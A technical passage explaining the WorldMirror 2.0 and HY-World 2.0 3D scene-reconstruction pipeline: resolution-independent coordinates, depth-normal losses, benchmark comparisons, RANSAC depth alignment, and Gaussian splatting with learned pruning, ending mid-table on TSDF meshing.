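WorldMirror builds on VGGT, which *TurboVGGT* (2026) describes as a pioneering model for this kind of reconstruction. VGGT cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a token. Some attention layers relate tokens within one image, and others relate tokens across all the images, so the model can compare a chair leg in one photograph with the same leg in another. Decoders then turn the tokens into full-size maps.

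Comparisons with WorldMirror often include π³ ("pi-cubed"), MapAnything and Depth Anything 3 (DA3). Unlike VGGT, which uses one image as a fixed reference, π³ has no reference image, so the order of the photographs doesn't matter. MapAnything accepts different combinations of images, camera data and depth. DA3 predicts a depth map and the line of sight of each pixel.

Liu and colleagues started from VGGT's trained weights, added decoders for normals and Gaussians, and let users supply extra data:

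- **Camera pose.** A program shifts and scales the scene so that the farthest camera is 1 unit from the centre. A small network turns the camera's position (three numbers) and rotation (four numbers) into one token.
- **Lens data.** The program divides the focal length and the image centre by the image's width and height. For the example photograph this gives 800/960 = 0.83, 800/640 = 1.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which become another token.
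- **Depth map.** The program scales the depths to between 0 and 1, cuts the map into patches and adds each one to the matching image token.

Adding the depth patches leaves the number of tokens unchanged. When Liu and colleagues made them separate tokens instead, the computation for one image rose by about half and the results were slightly worse.

During training, the model received each kind of extra data only half of the time, so it works with any combination. When tested without extra data on 7-Scenes, a dataset of indoor rooms, it had an error of 0.044. A version that always had the extra data during training did worse, with an error of 0.068. A version that never had it had an error of 0.047, so learning to use cameras and depth didn't make the model worse at working from photographs alone.

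For points and depth, the model also predicts a confidence w for every pixel. If e is the error at that pixel, the main part of the training loss is

w · e − α · log w

where α is a constant. The loss is smallest when w = α/e. A pixel with a typical error of 2 centimetres should therefore get five times the confidence of one with an error of 10 centimetres.

The Gaussian decoder predicts one Gaussian per pixel, and a program thins them out where several photographs show the same surface. The team trained the decoder by rendering the scene from both the input views and held-out views. Training without the held-out views lowered PSNR from 20.29 to 18.51 in a test with two photographs.

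Liu and colleagues trained the Gaussian decoder last, with the rest of the network frozen, because training shared weights to produce good-looking pictures conflicts with training them to produce accurate geometry. When they trained everything together, the error on NRGBD, another indoor dataset, rose from 0.041 to 0.084. The full training took about 70 hours on 32 H20 processors.

The first version was less accurate with moving scenes and driving footage, and it worked only with images about 300 to 700 pixels across. *HY-World 2.0* aims to fix three weaknesses: poor results at unfamiliar resolutions, depth maps that don't match the surface normals, and the computing resources needed to process many images.

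### Coordinates that fit any resolution

A transformer has no built-in representation of where a patch lies in the image. WorldMirror 1.0 numbered the patches 0, 1, 2 and so on, and encoded the numbers with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE rotates the values in each token by angles proportional to the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

If a model trains on rows of 8 patches, its training covers only positions 0 to 7. At twice the resolution, the same row has 16 patches, and positions 8 to 15 were never in the training data. Distances measured in patches also double, so a chair that was two patches wide is now four patches wide.

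WorldMirror 2.0 replaces the patch number i with a coordinate between −1 and 1. For a row of n patches, it is

x = (2i + 1)/n − 1

| Patches in the row | First | Second | Last | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.875 | −0.625 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 16 | −0.9375 | −0.8125 | 0.9375 | 0.125 |

The chair is now 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 units wide at the lower resolution and 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 units wide at the higher one. The HY-World team describes this as turning extrapolation into interpolation, which is nearly accurate. The two outermost patches in the row of 16 lie beyond the range of the row of 8 by only a quarter of the lower-resolution spacing.

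### Using normals to improve depth

WorldMirror 1.0 learned depth and normals separately, so it could produce a bumpy depth map of a wall together with smooth normals for the same wall. Version 2.0 adds a loss that connects the two. A program computes normals from the predicted depth map and compares them with target normals:

L = average of arccos(N_depth · N_target)

Both normals have length 1, so the arccosine of their dot product is the angle between them. In the earlier example, a 5-millimetre depth error tilted the wall's normal by 45 degrees. That error is only 0.125% of the distance to the wall, so it barely affects an ordinary depth loss, but the new loss penalizes such errors heavily.

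For rendered scenes, the target normals come from the exact depth. Real datasets often have noisy or incomplete depth measurements, so the team used another network to estimate normals from each photograph. These estimated targets are called pseudo-labels.

Separate depth estimates, which the HY-World team could have used instead, can differ in scale, as they do for the views of a panorama. If a wall's estimated depth is 4 metres in one photograph and 4.4 in another, the point cloud contains two walls. The team saw this kind of layering in its point clouds. Normals avoid the problem because multiplying every depth by 1.1 lengthens the vectors between neighbouring points without changing their directions, so both photographs still give the same normal for the wall.

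For the same reason, normals can't show whether the wall is 4 or 4.4 metres away. The model has to learn distance from measured depth and rendered scenes. Depth pseudo-labels can also work if a team corrects them carefully. DA3's developers trained a model on synthetic scenes and used it to refine noisy depth in other data. *SpatialBench* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits this step for much of DA3's accuracy.

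Some pixels, such as those showing sky or glass, have no useful depth. With WorldMirror 1.0, users had to choose a confidence threshold to remove them. Version 2.0 has another decoder that predicts the probability p that a pixel's depth is valid. The loss is −log p for a valid pixel and −log(1 − p) for an invalid one. For a window pixel labeled invalid, the loss is 2.30 if p = 0.9 and 0.11 if p = 0.1.

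These labels are exact in rendered scenes, while in real photographs a program marks sky, extreme depths and large jumps in depth as invalid. Excluding the jumps removes the points that float between the chair and the wall, but it could also teach the model to discard thin objects, which consist almost entirely of edges.

### A token budget and three training stages

Liu and colleagues trained version 1.0 with 24 images per processor, and each image had 100,000 to 250,000 pixels. A batch of the smallest images therefore had only 40% as many tokens as a batch of the largest and left much of the memory unused.

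Version 2.0 starts from a fixed number of tokens per processor, for example 25,000. The program first chooses a resolution and then calculates how many images fit:

maximum number of images = min(48, 25,000 / tokens per image), rounded down

Here 48 is an example of the cap on the number of images. Take two reduced copies of the example photograph, and assume patches of 14 by 14 pixels, as in VGGT:

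| Image size | Patches | Tokens per image | Maximum number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 × 560 | 60 × 40 | 2,400 | 10 |
| 420 × 280 | 30 × 20 | 600 | 41 |

The program then picks a random number of images up to this maximum. If it picks 20 of the smaller images, they use 12,000 tokens, and it can fill the other 13,000 with images of another scene. This also let the team widen the range of training image sizes to between 50,000 and 500,000 pixels.

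The training has three stages:

1. The geometry decoders (points, depth, normals and cameras) learn from the datasets' own labels.
2. The team adds the loss that connects depth and normals, and greatly increases the share of synthetic scenes, including new ones from Unreal Engine.
3. The team freezes everything else and trains the Gaussian decoder, which starts from the depth decoder's weights.

### How accurate the reconstructions are

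The HY-World team tested both versions at three resolutions: low (252 by 182 pixels), medium (518 by 378) and high (1,036 by 756). It tested the other models only at medium resolution.

The first test compares predicted points with real ones. Accuracy is the average distance from a predicted point to the nearest real one, and completeness is the average distance from a real point to the nearest predicted one. Lower is better for both. The distances are conventionally in metres for the indoor datasets, 7-Scenes and NRGBD, and in millimetres for DTU, which shows small objects.

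| Model | 7-Scenes: accuracy | 7-Scenes: completeness | NRGBD: accuracy | NRGBD: completeness | DTU: accuracy | DTU: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 1.338 | 1.896 |
| π³ | 0.048 | 0.072 | **0.026** | **0.028** | 1.198 | 1.849 |
| WorldMirror 1.0, medium | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 1.017 | **1.780** |
| WorldMirror 1.0, high | 0.079 | 0.087 | 0.077 | 0.093 | 2.271 | 2.113 |
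| WorldMirror 2.0, medium | **0.033** | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 1.005 | 1.892 |
| WorldMirror 2.0, high | 0.037 | **0.040** | 0.046 | 0.053 | **0.845** | 1.904 |

The second table covers cameras, depth, new views and normals. The camera score is the percentage of image pairs whose relative camera pose is correct within a given angle, averaged over all angles up to 30 degrees. The relative depth error is the size of the error divided by the true depth. The new-view scores measure how closely images rendered from the predicted Gaussians at unseen positions match real photographs. The normal error is the average angle between the predicted and true surface normals on ScanNet, an indoor dataset.

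| Model | Camera score | Relative depth error | New-view PSNR | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 77.62 | 0.256 | – | – |
| π³ | 85.90 | **0.151** | – | – |
| AnySplat | – | – | 18.57 | – |
| StableNormal | – | – | – | 16.0° |
| WorldMirror 1.0, low | 80.55 | 0.225 | 20.38 | 14.4° |
| WorldMirror 1.0, medium | 86.13 | 0.178 | **21.34** | 13.8° |
| WorldMirror 1.0, high | 66.29 | 0.195 | 17.78 | 17.6° |
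| WorldMirror 2.0, low | 83.43 | 0.199 | 20.14 | 12.7° |
| WorldMirror 2.0, medium | 86.48 | 0.167 | 20.07 | **12.3°** |
| WorldMirror 2.0, high | **86.89** | 0.162 | 19.98 | 12.5° |

Version 2.0 fixes the problem with high resolution. The camera score at high resolution rises from 66.29 to 86.89, which means the average error falls from about 10 degrees to about 4 (counting errors above 30 degrees as 30). The accuracy error on 7-Scenes falls from 0.079 to 0.037. The high-resolution images have about 783,000 pixels, well above the 500,000-pixel limit in training, so the new coordinates probably help the model handle image sizes it wasn't trained on.

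But these comparisons make the upgrade look larger than it is in practice. Version 1.0 was never trained on images that large, and its users could shrink their photographs. Compared with version 1.0 at medium resolution, version 2.0 at high resolution improves the camera score by less than a point and reduces the 7-Scenes error from 0.043 to 0.037. When version 2.0 goes from medium to high resolution, both NRGBD errors and the accuracy error on 7-Scenes rise, although the team says that its performance holds steady or improves on every benchmark.

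π³ is clearly better on NRGBD and has a lower relative depth error. Version 2.0 does get slightly more pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth (81.5% against 80.5%), so a small number of large errors may explain its higher average.

*HY-World 2.0* lists RealEstate10K as the dataset for its depth test, which is probably a mistake. Its scores for VGGT and π³ match the averages of four tests in *WorldMirror*, and those tests used NYUv2, KITTI and Sintel.

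WorldMirror 2.0 most clearly does worse than version 1.0 at rendering new views. At medium resolution, PSNR drops from 21.34 to 20.07, so the typical pixel error is about 16% larger. SSIM, which compares local structure, falls from 0.709 to 0.680, although version 2.0 reaches the best SSIM of all at high resolution (0.726). Someone who wants Gaussians directly from medium-resolution photographs may therefore be better off with version 1.0. The drop shouldn't affect generated worlds much, because world generation takes only depth and normals from WorldMirror 2.0 and optimizes its Gaussians separately.

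Optimization also helps with real photographs. Liu and colleagues optimized version 1.0's Gaussians for 1,000 steps. With 64 images per scene from the DL3DV dataset, this raised PSNR from 21.25 to 23.86 in 45 seconds.

Normals improved the most consistently. At medium resolution, version 2.0's average errors on ScanNet, NYUv2 and iBims-1 are 12.3, 13.9 and 14.2 degrees, against 16.0, 16.2 and 17.1 for the best specialized models in the comparison. We would expect this improvement from the new normal labels, but the team compares only the finished versions, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

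### What cameras and depth add

When the HY-World team also supplied camera poses, lens data and depth maps, version 2.0's accuracy error on 7-Scenes at high resolution fell from 0.037 to 0.012. These inputs nearly determine the answer, because a formula can calculate each pixel's position in space from exact depth and camera data, without a neural network. The result mainly shows that the model makes good use of the data it is given.

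A more useful test supplies only the camera poses, as happens during generation, when WorldNav has already planned them. Liu and colleagues ran this test on version 1.0. Supplying the poses reduced the accuracy error from 0.043 to 0.023 on 7-Scenes and from 0.041 to 0.029 on NRGBD, but only from 1.017 to 0.990 on DTU.

In generated worlds the poses are never quite right, because WorldStereo 2.0 follows its path imperfectly. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested version 1.0 with incorrect data:

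| Data supplied | 7-Scenes error | DTU error |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.044 | 0.982 |
| Exact camera poses | 0.022 | 0.966 |
| Poses rotated by 20° | 0.023 | 0.976 |
| Poses with random shifts (σ = 0.1) | 0.024 | 0.967 |
| Lens values scaled by 0.6 | 0.051 | 2.691 |
| Exact depth | 0.058 | 0.790 |
| Depth with 10% random error | 0.064 | 1.387 |

The model still works well when given wrong camera poses, including random shifts in position. However, the rotation test uses one fixed angle, and rotation errors that differ from view to view might reduce accuracy more. On the DTU dataset, providing a badly wrong focal length gives far worse results than providing none, so users who only have a guess are better off leaving it out.

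Exact depth raises the error on 7-Scenes here from 0.044 to 0.058, but in the paper's main results it lowers the error from 0.043 to 0.038. The increase conflicts with the paper's claim that extra data helps across all tasks.

The HY-World team also compared version 2.0 with MapAnything and Pow3R, another model that accepts camera data and depth. Version 2.0 did best with every combination of extra data, but the team ran all the models at high resolution, which favors version 2.0 if the others weren't trained at that resolution.

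For the generation process, the team gave the same camera poses to version 2.0, MapAnything and DA3. In the published examples, version 2.0's point clouds fit together better than those of the other two. But version 2.0 struggles with difficult outdoor scenes, and the next stage still has to fit its depth maps to the panoramic point cloud.

### Speed and memory

Every token can influence every other token across all the images. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs, so computation rises quickly with the number of images. A set of 128 medium-sized images has about 128,000 tokens.

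Version 2.0 uses three techniques to reduce the time and memory. It stores most numbers with 16 bits instead of 32 (a format called BF16). Sequence parallelism divides the tokens among several processors, and then gives each processor whole images to decode. The third technique, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), divides the model's weights among the processors. The team measured the following times and memory per processor on Nvidia H20s with medium-sized images:

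| Setup | 32 images | 128 images | 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor, 32 bits | 2.45 s, 25.0 GB | 18.00 s, 59.3 GB | Out of memory |
| One processor, BF16 | 2.11 s, 15.1 GB | 16.96 s, 41.7 GB | 56.96 s, 75.1 GB |
| Four processors, 32 bits, divided tokens | 1.09 s, 25.6 GB | 6.27 s, 61.5 GB | Out of memory |
| Four processors, all three techniques | 0.93 s, 14.0 GB | 5.60 s, 42.7 GB | 17.52 s, 78.8 GB |

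With all three techniques on four processors, 128 images take 5.60 seconds instead of 18.00, a speed-up of 3.2 times. Nearly all of that speed-up comes from the extra processors. BF16 accounts for nearly all of the memory savings. At 128 images, one processor with BF16 needs slightly less memory than each of the four does, so adding processors doesn't make room for more images in these tests.

Leaving out the Gaussians may save more memory. Liu and colleagues found that version 1.0 used 60.5 gigabytes for 256 images with Gaussians, but about 23 for depth, points or normals. One H20 GPU could handle up to 1,024 images for these outputs and 360 for Gaussians.

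### How it compares with newer models

The HY-World team's tables of point, camera and depth scores leave out DA3 and MapAnything, although both models already existed. Independent tests only partly make up for this. Peng and colleagues tested 41 model variants on the same images from 19 datasets. They cite the 2025 paper for WorldMirror, so they probably tested version 1.0. The table shows their results for medium-sized sets of images. The F-score is the same measure as F1 in the WorldStereo 2.0 tests.

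| Model | Relative depth error | Camera score | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapAnything | 0.146 | 57.9 | 0.420 |
| WorldMirror | 0.118 | 67.4 | 0.575 |
| VGGT | 0.125 | 68.7 | 0.661 |
| π³ | 0.082 | 74.9 | 0.649 |
| DA3-Giant | 0.086 | 77.6 | **0.742** |
| VGGT-Ω | **0.067** | **79.5** | 0.706 |

In Peng and colleagues' tests, WorldMirror falls behind VGGT on cameras and reconstruction, even though it started from VGGT's weights and beat VGGT in the WorldMirror paper. The choice of scenes may explain this. Peng and colleagues included driving footage, moving scenes and video from cameras on robots' wrists, while the WorldMirror paper tested point reconstruction on indoor rooms and small objects. Version 2.0 may do better, but its gains over version 1.0 at medium resolution are small compared with WorldMirror's gap to DA3 and VGGT-Ω.

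*VGGT-Ω* (2026) takes a simpler approach than WorldMirror. The model predicts only cameras and depth maps, and a program can calculate the points from those.

*SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) ranked 52 models but did not include WorldMirror. VGGT-Ω came first overall, followed by π³-X, a newer version of π³. DA3-Giant was best at reconstruction from several images. No model was best on every dataset, and all of them did much worse on large scenes the researchers recorded themselves. The best F-score for reconstruction was 0.63 on public datasets and 0.20 on the new scenes.

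Chen and colleagues also show that measured depth error depends heavily on the scoring method. A program has to align the scale of a predicted depth map with the real one before comparing them. Changing only the alignment method raised the relative depth errors of VGGT-Ω and DA3 by 55 to 59%. WorldMirror 2.0's error at high resolution is only 7% higher than π³'s, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from that difference.

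Newer work has also tested version 2.0's Gaussians. *SplatAnything* (2026) uses what appears to be this output as a baseline, with and without camera poses. *Genie Sim PanoWorld* reports that its own Gaussian decoder beats both DA3 and HY-World 2.0 on panoramic video of indoor scenes. That test favours a system built for panoramas, whereas WorldMirror 2.0 is designed for ordinary images.

The generation process gives WorldMirror 2.0 known camera poses and needs both depth and normals in return, so a better depth score alone would not make another model a suitable replacement. VGGT-Ω predicts no normals, and Chen and colleagues don't list it among the models that accept cameras as input. π³-X and one version of DA3 accept cameras, so they would be more natural candidates, with a separate model for the normals if necessary.

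## Assembling the views into one scene

The last stage combines the panoramic point cloud with the keyframes from WorldStereo 2.0, trains 3D Gaussians from the result, and extracts a mesh.

### Putting every depth map on the same scale

The program selects some of the keyframes and passes them to WorldMirror 2.0, together with perspective views cut from the panorama and all the camera poses. The network returns a depth map and a normal map for each view. These depth maps don't match the point cloud because of scale ambiguity. The red chair may be 4 metres from the camera in the point cloud but 1.8 metres away in the depth map.

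To fix this, the program draws the panoramic point cloud from each keyframe's camera pose, recording distances instead of colours. The result is a guidance depth map with many holes. The program then looks for a scale γ and a shift β that turn the predicted depth into the guidance depth:

aligned depth = γ · predicted depth + β

Only pixels that pass all of these tests count towards the fit:

- The network's confidence is high enough, the point cloud covers the pixel, and the pixel isn't on the outline of an object.
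- The normals from the two sources are no more than 90 degrees apart. When a keyframe shows the back of the chair, the cloud may supply points from its front, whose normals face the other way.
- The difference between the two depths isn't extreme compared with other pixels.
- The pixel doesn't show sky, according to the segmentation model SAM3.

Some bad pixels can still get through. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

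| What the pixel shows | Predicted depth | Guidance depth | 2 · predicted + 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top edge of the chair's back | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Floor | 2.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Shelf | 2.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Wall | 3.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Side of the chair | 1.9 | 7.0 | 4.2 |

The last row is wrong because the panorama never showed the side of the chair. The cloud has no points there, so the drawing shows the wall behind the chair. An ordinary least-squares fit to all five pixels would move the chair's top edge from 4.0 to 5.1 metres.

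*HY-World 2.0* uses RANSAC (random sample consensus) instead. The program picks two pixels at random, calculates the line through them, and counts how many other pixels fit it. The chair's top edge and the wall give a line with γ = 2 and β = 0.4, which also fits the floor and the shelf. The side of the chair and the floor give a line with γ = −5 and β = 16.5, which fits nothing else. After many tries, the program keeps the line that fits the most pixels.

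In practice, the program fits disparity, which is 1 divided by depth, so nearby objects have more influence on the fit. Overestimating the depth by 1 metre changes the disparity by 0.167 for an object 2 metres away, but by only 0.002 for one 20 metres away.

The fit can still fail when the cloud covers too little of a keyframe, so *HY-World 2.0* also compares the fits with one another by calculating where each would move nine anchor depths spread evenly across the scene's depth range. Comparing γ and β directly would be misleading, because a larger scale with a smaller shift can give nearly the same depths.

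Suppose the anchors run from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and the median result at each anchor matches γ = 2 and β = 0.4. A keyframe with γ = 1 and β = 3 maps the anchor 2.5 to 5.5, close to the median of 5.4. But it maps the anchor 1 to 4.0 instead of 2.4, an error of 67%. The program scores each keyframe by its largest relative error over the nine anchors.

Keyframes that score above the 90th percentile count as outliers. The program gives each outlier the γ and β of the nearest non-outlier keyframe in the same clip. If every keyframe in a clip is an outlier, it discards all of that clip's depth maps.

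This rule always flags about a tenth of the keyframes, however good or bad the fits are. With 300 keyframes, it replaces about 30 fits. Replacing them does little harm if all 300 fits are good, since neighbouring keyframes should have similar fits. But if 60 are bad, about 30 bad fits would remain.

The program then converts the aligned depth maps into points and adds them to the panoramic cloud. To remove duplicates, it divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and thins out the points in each. The cloud now includes the back of the chair. Because the panoramic cloud is the reference for every fit, the alignment can't correct errors in it. If the panorama's depth map put a wall half a metre too far away, the new points on that wall would be too far away as well.

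### A slower method that bends the geometry

A linear fit can move and stretch a depth map, but it can't straighten a chair leg that the video model bent differently in two views. *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* (Höllein and Nießner, 2026) presents a method that can correct such distortions. The HY-World team calls this method video2world and compares its own with it.

Video2world also starts with predicted depth, from Depth Anything 3. It then uses iterative closest point (ICP) to align one image at a time with a model merged from all the earlier images. For each new point, the program finds the nearest point in the model, within 5 centimetres at first and within 3 later, and moves the new points to close the gaps. A separate program matches details between images to correct larger errors. In the finest round, a small neural network also lets each point move separately, with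 a penalty if neighbouring points move differently. A final optimization adjusts all the images together.

While training the Gaussians, the program bends the scene to match the distortions in each image before comparing the two. The stored scene can then stay straight even though the images are inconsistent with one another.

The HY-World team ran both methods on 300 images from WorldStereo 2.0, the most that video2world could fit into the memory of one H20 processor. Video2world took about 5 hours per scene, and the linear alignment took less than 2 minutes. The 5 hours are plausible because Höllein and Nießner report 25 minutes for aligning 50 images on an Nvidia A6000. At that rate, 300 images would take two and a half hours, and alignment would probably slow down as the model that the program has to search grows.

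According to the HY-World team, the linear fits are faster because they don't depend on one another, whereas Video2world can't align an image until it has merged the earlier ones. The team's own timings come from a system that divides its networks among several processors, so the two methods may not have run on equal hardware. But the gap is at least 150-fold, which is far too large for a few extra processors to explain.

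The evidence on quality is weaker because it rests on example images. From these, the team judges the two point clouds comparable and its own Gaussians more detailed. It argues that WorldStereo 2.0's views are consistent enough not to need bending, unlike those of SEVA, a video model that Höllein and Nießner used in many of their tests.

Bending clearly helped on four SEVA scenes. Höllein and Nießner measured how well neighbouring frames of the finished scene matched after correcting for camera movement. The full method scored 86.88, compared with 64.93 when the program could only move and rotate each image's points as a block. The same test on WorldStereo 2.0's views would show whether they can do without bending, but the HY-World team doesn't report it.

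Neither method can fix inconsistent views. In one of Höllein and Nießner's examples, a street lamp appears only when the camera returns to a place it has already visited. Their finished scene shows the lamp from both viewpoints, because the training averages over all the images. If two of HY-World's keyframes show different backs for the chair, the result will likely be a similar compromise.

### What the Gaussians store, and how they learn

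Training starts with one Gaussian at each point of the enlarged cloud. The method comes from *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023). A Gaussian has three numbers for its position, three for its size along each axis, four for its rotation and one for its opacity. Kerbl and colleagues kept size and rotation separate because small adjustments to a combined shape matrix could easily produce one that doesn't describe a valid ellipsoid.

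The remaining numbers describe colour. In the original method, a Gaussian's colour changes with the viewing direction, so a highlight on a polished table moves as the viewer walks past. The method builds this colour from spherical harmonics, a set of fixed patterns over all directions:

colour(direction) = c₀ · Y₀ + c₁ · Y₁(direction) + c₂ · Y₂(direction) + …

Y₀ is the same in every direction, and the later patterns add finer and finer variation. The usual version, which *RadSplat* (2024) also uses, has 16 patterns. Each pattern needs one number for each of the three colour channels, which makes 48 numbers for colour and 59 in total for a complete Gaussian.

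HY-World 2.0 stores only red, green and blue values for color, which reduces the total to 14 numbers per Gaussian. At four bytes per number, a scene with 1.4 million Gaussians takes up about 78 megabytes instead of 330.

The team's other reason is quality. It found that generated scenes hardly change colour with the viewing direction, and that spherical harmonics often led to wrong colours from new viewpoints. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose two keyframes show the same patch of the chair's seat from slightly different directions, at x = −0.2 and x = 0.2, where x is the sideways part of the direction. The patch has a brightness of 0.50 in one and 0.60 in the other, only because the video model was inconsistent. A plain colour ends up somewhere between the two. A colour that may vary with x can match both exactly:

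brightness = 0.55 + 0.25 · x

But the patch now has a brightness of 0.775 when seen from far to the side, at x = 0.9. The training has fitted a small inconsistency as if it were a reflection, and this has exaggerated it.

Höllein and Nießner had the same concern, so they started with plain colours, added the other patterns only for shiny scenes, and froze the cameras and positions while training those patterns. *Mobile-4DGS* (2026) reports that others also prefer to use few patterns, because this is compact and numerically stable. With plain colours, though, any highlight in the keyframes stays in the same place on the table wherever the viewer stands.

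The training compares drawings of the scene with the keyframes and with views cut from the panorama. The loss has four parts:

L = L_colour + L_geometry + L_shape + L_mask

The colour loss combines the average difference between pixels, SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the images. The formula in *HY-World 2.0* adds SSIM itself, which is higher for more similar images. This is presumably shorthand for 1 − SSIM, since minimising SSIM would make the images less similar.

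**Geometry.** Colour alone doesn't fix distance, because a white wall looks the same if some of its Gaussians float half a metre in front of it. The geometry part therefore compares the drawing's depth with the aligned depth maps, and its surface normals with normals from MoGe-2, the model that also estimated the panorama's depth:

L_geometry = λ_d · |depth − aligned depth| + λ_n · (1 − cos(angle between normals))

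Here λ_d and λ_n are fixed weights. The depth term applies only to the keyframes that have an aligned depth map, which saves computation. Normals need no alignment, so the normal term applies to every image. A normal that is 10 degrees off gives a loss of 0.015 before weighting, and one that is 45 degrees off gives 0.29.

**Shape.** This part penalizes very thin, sharp Gaussians, because one that points straight at the training camera looks like a small dot from there but a long streak from the side.

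**Mask.** The last part limits the number of Gaussians.

### Why the sky grows floating patches

The enlarged cloud has far more points than necessary in the sky and on flat walls, and too few in the weave of the chair's seat. Thinning the cloud evenly removes the excess but also damages the fine detail.

Kerbl and colleagues' method can add Gaussians during training. It finds Gaussians that the loss keeps pushing towards new positions, a sign that they don't fit the images well, and copies them or splits them into smaller ones. This restores the detail in the seat but also creates floaters, which are patches of colour that hang in the air.

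Most of HY-World's floaters come from the sky, which has no depth to check against. A blue Gaussian 5 metres above the street matches a blue pixel as well as a Gaussian far beyond the rooftops does. Viewers notice the mistake only when they move and the blue patch slides in front of a building.

Höllein and Nießner avoid this risk by not adding any Gaussians during training. They filter their point cloud so that it is dense everywhere from the start. The HY-World team separates the sky points from the rest and allows new Gaussians only outside the sky.

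### A learned switch for each Gaussian

Growth still leaves millions of Gaussians, many of them redundant. To remove these, HY-World 2.0 uses a method from Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *MaskGaussian*. It gives each Gaussian a switch M, which is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). The formula for a pixel's colour becomes

c = M₁c₁σ₁T₁ + M₂c₂σ₂T₂ + …, with T₁ = 1 and Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ(1 − Mₖσₖ)

As before, c stands for colour, σ for opacity and T for the remaining light. When every switch is on, this is the ordinary formula. A Gaussian that is switched off adds no colour and blocks no light.

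In the earlier example of a red Gaussian (opacity 0.6) in front of a white one (opacity 0.9), the white one contributed 0.36 of the pixel's colour. If the red one is turned off, T₂ becomes 1 and the white one contributes 0.9.

At every training step, the program randomly switches each Gaussian on or off, with a probability set by that Gaussian's two learned scores. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax makes it possible to train the scores despite the random draw.

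Even when a Gaussian is off, the program can calculate how the pixel would change with the Gaussian on:

change in colour = σₖ · Tₖ · (cₖ − bₖ)

where bₖ is the colour that the Gaussians behind it produce on their own. Take only the green part of the colour, and suppose it is 0.1 for the red Gaussian and 1.0 for the white one. With the red Gaussian off, the pixel has a green value of 0.9. Switching it on would change this by 0.6 · 1 · (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.48, to 0.42. If the keyframe shows the red chair at this pixel, with a green value of 0.2, the change is an improvement, and training raises the Gaussian's probability. If the keyframe shows the white wall, training lowers it.

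While it is off, a Gaussian updates only its probability. Its position, shape and colour stay as they were.

An older approach multiplies the opacity by the switch instead. The drawing program skips any Gaussian with zero opacity, so one that is off gets no training signal. It falls behind as the rest of the scene improves, looks useless when it next comes on, and is soon permanently removed. Liu, Zhong and colleagues call this a "death spiral". They compared the two approaches on the MipNeRF360 scenes, adjusting the settings to keep the older one from removing too many Gaussians. The older approach reached a PSNR of 27.37 with 1.84 million Gaussians, while theirs reached 27.42 with 1.17 million.

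Without a cost for being on, most switches would have little reason to turn off. The mask part of the loss supplies one:

L_mask = λ_m · (share of Gaussians that are on)²

Squaring makes the pressure grow with the share of Gaussians that are on, so it is twice as strong when all of them are on as when half are. In the original method, the program regularly draws each Gaussian's switch ten times and deletes the Gaussian if it never comes on. A Gaussian with a 50% probability of being on in each draw has a 0.1% chance of being deleted at each check, and one with a 5% probability has a 60% chance.

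### Six million Gaussians or one million

The HY-World team tested these choices on ten scenes, with 20 test views for each. Lower is better for LPIPS.

| Version | Gaussians | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the full cloud | 6.000 million | **25.176** | **0.751** | **0.209** |
| Evenly thinned cloud | 1.000 million | 24.504 | 0.720 | 0.276 |
| + new Gaussians during training | 5.254 million | 25.158 | 0.750 | 0.210 |
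| + MaskGaussian | 1.383 million | 25.017 | 0.747 | 0.216 |
| + no new Gaussians in the sky | 1.381 million | 25.023 | 0.747 | 0.215 |

Thinning the cloud cuts the number of Gaussians to a sixth, but PSNR falls by 0.67 decibels and LPIPS gets 32% worse. Adding Gaussians during training restores almost all of the quality, but it also brings the number of Gaussians most of the way back up. MaskGaussian then removes 74% of them and lowers PSNR by 0.14 decibels. The final version has 77% fewer Gaussians than the 6-million version, and its typical pixel error is 5.6% of the brightness range instead of 5.5%.

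That is a good tradeoff for a scene that has to run in real time. It is also consistent with Liu, Zhong and colleagues' results on real photographs, where the method removed 62 to 75% of the Gaussians, while PSNR fell by 0.02 decibels on two of their three datasets and rose on the third.

The final version has 38% more Gaussians than the evenly thinned one, which may explain part of its advantage. A cloud thinned to 1.38 million points would have been a fairer comparison.

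The sky rule makes almost no difference in the table. It saves 2,000 Gaussians and adds a negligible 0.006 decibels, so the scores are not evidence that the rule works. It may still be useful, because floaters are most visible from places far from the training cameras, and the test set may not include views from there. The difference may also be small because MaskGaussian had already removed most of the floaters.

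Höllein and Nießner raise a more general problem with these measures. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare a rendered view with a given image, but generated images contradict one another. A scene that resolves the contradictions has to differ from some of the images, which worsens its scores. Höllein and Nießner therefore left all three measures out of their evaluation. The HY-World team doesn't describe its test views, but they are probably generated too, since no photographs of these invented places exist. The large drop after thinning is still informative because all five versions are compared with the same images. Differences of a tenth of a decibel may reflect only how closely each version copies the inconsistencies.

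Reconstruction and alignment take 102 seconds, and training the Gaussians then takes 127. According to the *HY-World 2.0* model card, one script in Tencent's code prepares the aligned depth maps, normals and cameras, and another trains and exports the Gaussians.

### From Gaussians to a mesh

The Gaussians have no definite surface, so the system also extracts a mesh for collisions.

The program draws a colour image and a depth map of the finished scene from every training view. It combines them in a grid of voxels called a truncated signed distance function (TSDF). Each voxel stores its distance from the nearest surface along the camera's line of sight, positive in front of the surface and negative behind it. If several views cover the same voxel, the program averages their values.

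Suppose one view puts the wall at 4.00 metres and another at 4.04, and the voxels are 5 centimetres apart (again, the numbers are invented):

| Voxel at | Distance in view 1 | Distance in view 2 | Average |
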